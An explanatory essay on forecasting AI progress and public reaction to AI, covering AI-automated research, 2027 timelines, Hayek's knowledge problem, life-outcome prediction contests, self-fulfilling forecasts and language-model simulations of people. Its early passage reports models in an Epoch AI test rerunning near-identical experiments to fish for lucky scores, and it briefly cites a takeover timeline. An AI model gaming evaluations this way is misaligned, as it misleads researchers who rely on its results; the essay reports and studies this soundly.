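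A few weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company could need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady, and that help would not be visible in the trend.

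*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with a good idea without human help. Epoch gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a new training method. The target was the improvement from self-distillation policy optimisation, a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced that method.

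On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI corrected for the method slowing training and left out gains from repeated runs. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

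Newer models that already knew about the human method still didn't match it. Since they didn't need to invent anything, their failure suggests that carrying out an idea can be as hard as having one. More chips might not have helped the two original models, because they used much of their computing power on pointless repeats. However, this was only one task, and an AI that can't complete a project alone can still save a human researcher a lot of time.

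*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents lack creativity and judgment. It adds that further bottlenecks may appear once AI overcomes these limitations, including some that nobody has recognised because they aren't yet slowing progress.

### A forecast for 2027

New evidence can quickly change forecasts of AI progress. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's dates moved only slightly in August.

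After METR published its report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI was now progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 per cent even in the version of their model with the fastest progress.

Using several methods, all the forecasters in the group now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

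| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

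The full model gives the earliest date because it lets each improvement in AI speed up the next, and because in a typical run AI already chooses experiments as well as an average researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required that the speed-up in May be only 1.2-fold, the date moved later.

The close agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on figures from the same company or on METR's estimate, and an error in either would shift several dates at once. Lifland and colleagues had not yet worked out why their model had been so wrong in August, and keeping only the runs that fit the latest figure doesn't fix the model's structure. Still, there is real evidence of a large acceleration, and ignoring it because the old model didn't predict it would be a worse mistake.

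Other people changed their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. Many others remain sceptical.

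### What the dates depend on

Forecasts depend heavily on both the current pace of progress and how much progress is still needed. If a superhuman AI researcher is two years away at the old pace, it would arrive in 13 months at 1.9 times that pace. It would take 22 months at the low end of METR's range, 1.1 times the old pace, and eight months at the high end, 2.9 times. If it is four years away at the old pace, all these times double.

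AI progress could then keep accelerating if the labour that AI supplies grows faster than the research needed for each further improvement. Suppose that each doubling in the efficiency of AI software doubles the labour that AI can supply, but that the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research. If labour is all that research needs, each doubling takes three quarters (1.5/2) as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next two take 4.5 and about 3.4 months, and the total stays under 24 months however many doublings follow. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so something else would have to slow the doublings before then.

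Research may also need computing for experiments. If the amount of computing stays fixed and it combines with labour in a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights, doubling the labour speeds up research by a factor of only √2, or about 1.41. Each doubling then takes about 6 per cent longer than the last (1.5/1.41 ≈ 1.06), so progress gradually slows. The same assumptions about AI and the difficulty of ideas can therefore lead to an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much experiments need computing.

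Forecasters do not know the value of ρ, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, or the ability an AI needs to replace a researcher. A faster computer would not help them with these questions, because the forecasting models already run on a laptop. A lack of knowledge can therefore limit the forecast even if a lack of computing power limits the research.

Unlike an outside forecaster, an AI company with a thousand times more computing power could immediately train models as large as those it had planned to train several years later and see what they can do. This would answer many questions about today's methods, but it would also make the advances the company was trying to predict arrive sooner.

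Companies could supply some of the knowledge that forecasts lack by giving some teams extra chips and others extra AI help, then comparing the teams and publishing the results. Even so, an experiment at today's scale could miss a bottleneck that appears only when AI does most of the research.

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody substantially slows development on purpose, but they are urging companies to pause and governments to reach an international agreement. Whether companies and governments will follow this advice is another unknown.

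## Forecasts of how society will respond to AI

Predicting whether governments will slow AI down requires predicting how voters, companies and legislators will react to AI and to one another. Long before modern AI, economists had a similar argument about whether a government could calculate what an economy should produce.

### Lange's computer and Hayek's missing facts

Economists can describe a whole economy as a set of equations, one for each good. Each equation sets the amount people want to buy equal to the amount producers want to make, given the prices of all goods. In the 1930s Friedrich Hayek and Lionel Robbins argued that socialist planners could never solve thousands of these equations. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find the right prices by trial and error, raising a price whenever a good ran short. In an essay published in 1967, he answered more simply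 that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a computing device from before the age of electronics.

Lange was right about the arithmetic. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, so a million goods, with one equation each, would require about 7 × 10^17. El Capitan could do that in under half a second. Real demand isn't linear, which makes the calculation harder, but with today's computers, the objection that there are too many equations largely no longer holds.

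A million equations in a million prices also contain a trillion coefficients, such as how much a rise in the price of steel reduces the demand for bicycles. A faster computer can't supply these numbers. As Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the facts are scattered among people and never "given" to a single mind. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by knowing which ships are about to leave half empty. Much of this knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statisticians have to combine things that differ in place and quality.

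*Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, goes further and argues that competition uncovers facts that would otherwise stay unknown. A café owner doesn't know whether her customers will accept an AI that takes their orders until she tries one, and her customers may not know either. Hayek thought economic theory could therefore predict only general patterns. An economist can predict that cheap machine translation will lead companies to translate more documents, but not which translators will lose their jobs.

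An opinion article in the Khaleej Times concludes that even an all-powerful language model couldn't handle such scattered knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, are less sure. They argue that AI lets a head office process more information and also turns local know-how into data that a company can copy. A shopkeeper used to know her customers' habits better than any distant executive, but Walmart can now learn a lot about its customers from its tills. Computing power lets a company process more data, while recording local know-how supplies missing facts, which eases a limit on knowledge. However, tills record only what people have already done, so they can't show how customers will behave when AI has changed their jobs.

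Simulations of an economy can easily assume away Hayek's problem. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a simulated planner with a simulated market in an invented economy of 150 industries. The planner's average loss, a score that combines shortages, inequality, pollution and other harms, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But the program gave the planner a table of how much each industry needs from every other, which the firms didn't use, and in a typical run about 41 per cent of the industries had no firm. Fernández Salguero accepts that the result doesn't show that planning works better.

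### 160 teams and 4,242 families

A simulated society would also need people who behave realistically, so it matters how well anyone can predict what happens to real people. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest test, the Fragile Families Challenge. Social scientists had followed thousands of American children from birth, interviewing their parents and teachers and visiting their homes. Researchers in the Challenge received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, mostly collected before the child turned ten. They also saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job, and had to predict the same outcomes for the rest.

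The organisers scored the predictions with this formula:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect prediction has an R² of 1, and one no better than guessing the average has an R² of 0. The best scores among the 160 teams were about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. At an R² of 0.2, the typical error was only 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average every time, since √0.8 is about 0.89. At 0.05, it was 2.5 per cent smaller.

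The best entries, many of which used complex machine learning, were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables. These were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine. Even the two most different sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the actual outcomes.

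(The scores for different outcomes aren't strictly comparable. Only 6 per cent of the families had been evicted, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is hard to compare between yes-or-no outcomes when some are much rarer than others.)

The Challenge's six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, and its 160 teams might have missed a good method. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models for each. Their models matched the Challenge's best results but didn't improve on them much. Most outcomes were hard to predict, and even for the easiest ones, the elaborate procedure was usually little better than a very simple one. More computing of this kind seems unlikely to improve predictions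 much with these data.

### What went wrong in the predictions

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy childhood, but after she turned nine her father died and her mother became depressed. Bella began to struggle at school and later dropped out. The grades of a boy called Charles averaged 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, although the model predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved his lessons to the basement, where he played video games instead.

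The survey missed some important facts that were already true at age nine. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning while her mother was in trouble. Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers, but the survey didn't record that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out of the house.

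Lundberg and colleagues divide the expected squared error into two parts:

total error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is how much outcomes vary among people whose recorded facts are identical. Learning error comes from misjudging the average outcome for such people. More computing can reduce only learning error. Data on more families would also reduce learning error, but not irreducible error, as in the case of Bella's father.

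Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error, but it could make learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 facts were a yes or no, there would be about 10^3,896 possible combinations, so no two families would be alike. A theory that picked out the few facts that matter would solve this problem, but Lundberg and colleagues see no sign that anyone has one. A language model may help a little. *LifeSentence* (2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary text can make up for a small sample because it has already learned a good deal about education, jobs and illness.

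### Unpredictable from which information?

In *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, Yan and Rahal (2025) object to calling any of this error irreducible. An outcome is unpredictable only relative to a particular set of information, and somebody may later find better information. Nobody could have foreseen Bella's grades from the survey data available when she was nine, but a teacher who knew her at 14 might have.

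In 1969, British researchers asked 11-year-olds to write a short essay imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used a language model to turn those essays into numbers and combined them with teachers' ratings and genetic data. The combination explained 38 per cent of the differences in how much education people had completed by age 33. A conventional model based on family background did about as poorly as the models in the Challenge. Wolfram's analysis required both modern computing and the essays collected decades earlier.

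More data of the same kind can help much less. In a contest described in *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch adults would have a child within three years. Some used a survey of about 1,400 people. Others used government registers of the whole population, which let them train models on about four million people. The contest used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and raises few false alarms.

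| Information used | F1 with the survey | F1 with the registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as age, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Only the person's stated plans for children | 0.64 | Not recorded |
| Everything, with the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Births were more common in the survey sample, which makes a high score easier to get. Correcting for this lowers the survey's best score to 0.63, but its model also made smaller errors than the register model when both predicted the same people. The register model hardly improved with data on more than the first 100,000 people. Two more advanced methods, one of them a large language model, scored 0.57. The large benefit of asking people about their plans is consistent with Hayek's views, since government records don't contain plans. Such questions would probably help less in forecasting the effects of AI, because most people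 have thought much harder about whether they want children than about what they would do if a machine took over their work.

Xu and colleagues think it is useful to estimate the best possible accuracy, because the estimate shows whether a better method is worth looking for. Sivak and colleagues made such an estimate by simulating chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. In their simulation, even a perfect model of the survey data would score only about 0.86 to 0.94. But they treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as chance, and a medical test might reveal some of those differences. So Yan and Rahal seem to be right that a limit on accuracy applies only to a given set of information. The estimate is still useful, because it shows that bad luck in conception doesn't explain most of the best model's errors.

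### Crowds can be harder to predict than their members

A government that wants to know how people will respond to AI usually cares about totals, which can be easy to predict even when individual behaviour isn't. In *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans*, the best model of individual lifespans had an R² of just 0.013, yet life insurers can predict total deaths well enough to stay in business. If each of a million people independently has a 15 per cent chance of having a child, the total will probably be within about 700 of 150,000.

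People don't react to a new technology independently. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which 14,341 visitors to a website could listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors were split into eight groups and could see how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song. The download counts in every group started at zero. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but most songs could finish almost anywhere in the ranking.

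Public opinion about AI could depend on chance events early on. If the first widely reported accident involves a hospital, people may demand different laws than if it involves a bank. A simulation with the right rules for how people influence one another could show the range of possible reactions and how likely each is, but not which one will happen.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than radiologists did. In a survey published in 2020, about half of 484 British medical students said AI had made them less likely to choose radiology. A forecast like Hinton's can therefore change the number of radiologists, which affects how much hospitals need AI.

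Suppose that AI would read 30 per cent of a country's scans in ten years if nobody published a forecast. If the health ministry forecasts that it will read p per cent, some students choose other careers, and hospitals use AI to fill the gap. The actual figure becomes

30 + 0.4p

If the ministry publishes 30 per cent, the result is 42 per cent and the forecast is wrong. But if it publishes 50 per cent, the result is 30 + 0.4 × 50, which is 50. This forecast is stable because it stays correct after people react to it, and it is also partly self-fulfilling.

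Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed in 1954 that there is a forecast that stays correct after people react to it whenever the outcome changes smoothly with the published figure. A forecast of 0 per cent can't be too high and a forecast of 100 per cent can't be too low, so some figure in that range must be exactly right.

People's reactions to a yes-or-no forecast may make either answer wrong. Suppose that a forecaster everyone trusts says parliament will pass a law restricting AI. The AI companies then spend heavily on lobbying and defeat it. If the forecaster says the law will fail, the companies save their money and it passes. Either forecast is wrong, much as Turing's program always does the opposite of what the test predicts. A forecast that gives a probability can still be correct if the companies adjust their lobbying gradually as the published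 probability changes. For example, if the law's real chance of passing is 90 per cent minus half the published figure, a forecast of 60 per cent is correct, because 90 minus 30 is 60.

The arithmetic is trivial, but it is hard to know how strongly people will react to a forecast. A ministry that published a new forecast every year could learn this by trial and error, but only if nothing else changed in the meantime. Keeping the forecast secret would avoid this reaction, but then nobody could use it to prepare. In financial markets the reaction is almost immediate. If traders believed a forecast that an AI company's shares would double next month, they would buy the shares today.

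### AI systems as forecasters

An AI might predict society's response without a simulation, by reading the news and estimating probabilities as a human forecaster does. Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 per cent gives 0.25.

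In 2024 Danny Halawi and colleagues at Berkeley built a system that searched for news articles about a question, summarised them and combined several forecasts from a language model. On questions from forecasting websites it scored 0.179, while the websites' human crowds scored 0.149 (lower is better). GPT-4 without news articles or extra training scored 0.206. Adding the articles lowered this to 0.186, and training a model on examples of good forecasts lowered it to 0.179, so most of the improvement came from the information in the articles.

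Better models have helped as well. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark of questions about events that haven't happened yet, so that a model can't have read the answers. In October 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 after an adjustment for difficulty, where lower is better. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests, scored 0.081. The institute calculated that if the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since that report, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed.

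Most questions in forecasting contests resolve within months, so even an AI that beat every superforecaster on them might not be much better at predicting how society will respond to AI in ten years.

### Simulated populations

Language models can also simulate individual people. In 2023 Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford built a virtual town with 25 characters, each run by a language model and given a memory of its experiences. They gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Within two simulated days, 13 of the 25 knew about the party, and five turned up. The characters behaved believably, but there was no real town to compare them with.

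The next year Park's team modelled real people. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. To simulate each person, the researchers gave a language model the transcript and asked it to answer as that person would. On a standard survey of social attitudes, the simulations matched 69 per cent of the real people's answers. When the real people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only 81 per cent of their own earlier answers, so the simulations did 85 per cent as well as the people themselves (69/81). When the same model was given only a person's age, sex, race and political views, it did 71 per cent as well, so the improvement came from having more information about each person.

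Other tests have had weaker results. Researchers at Columbia University built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 Americans from their answers to about 500 questions, then compared each twin's answers with the real person's in 19 new studies. The correlation averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's do.

Models are better at predicting averages over many people. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the results of 70 survey experiments, such as how much a message changes people's opinions. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, although it tended to exaggerate their size. Earlier, smaller models were less accurate, so computing power probably contributed to GPT-4's accuracy.

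A company or a ministry could already use simulated people to compare ten ways of explaining a new AI law before testing the best two on real voters. Predicting whether the law will last five years is much harder, because the simulated voters would also have to influence one another, lose jobs, change parties and react to events. The interviews behind Park's simulated Americans date from 2024, so they can't show how people felt about AI systems that appeared later.
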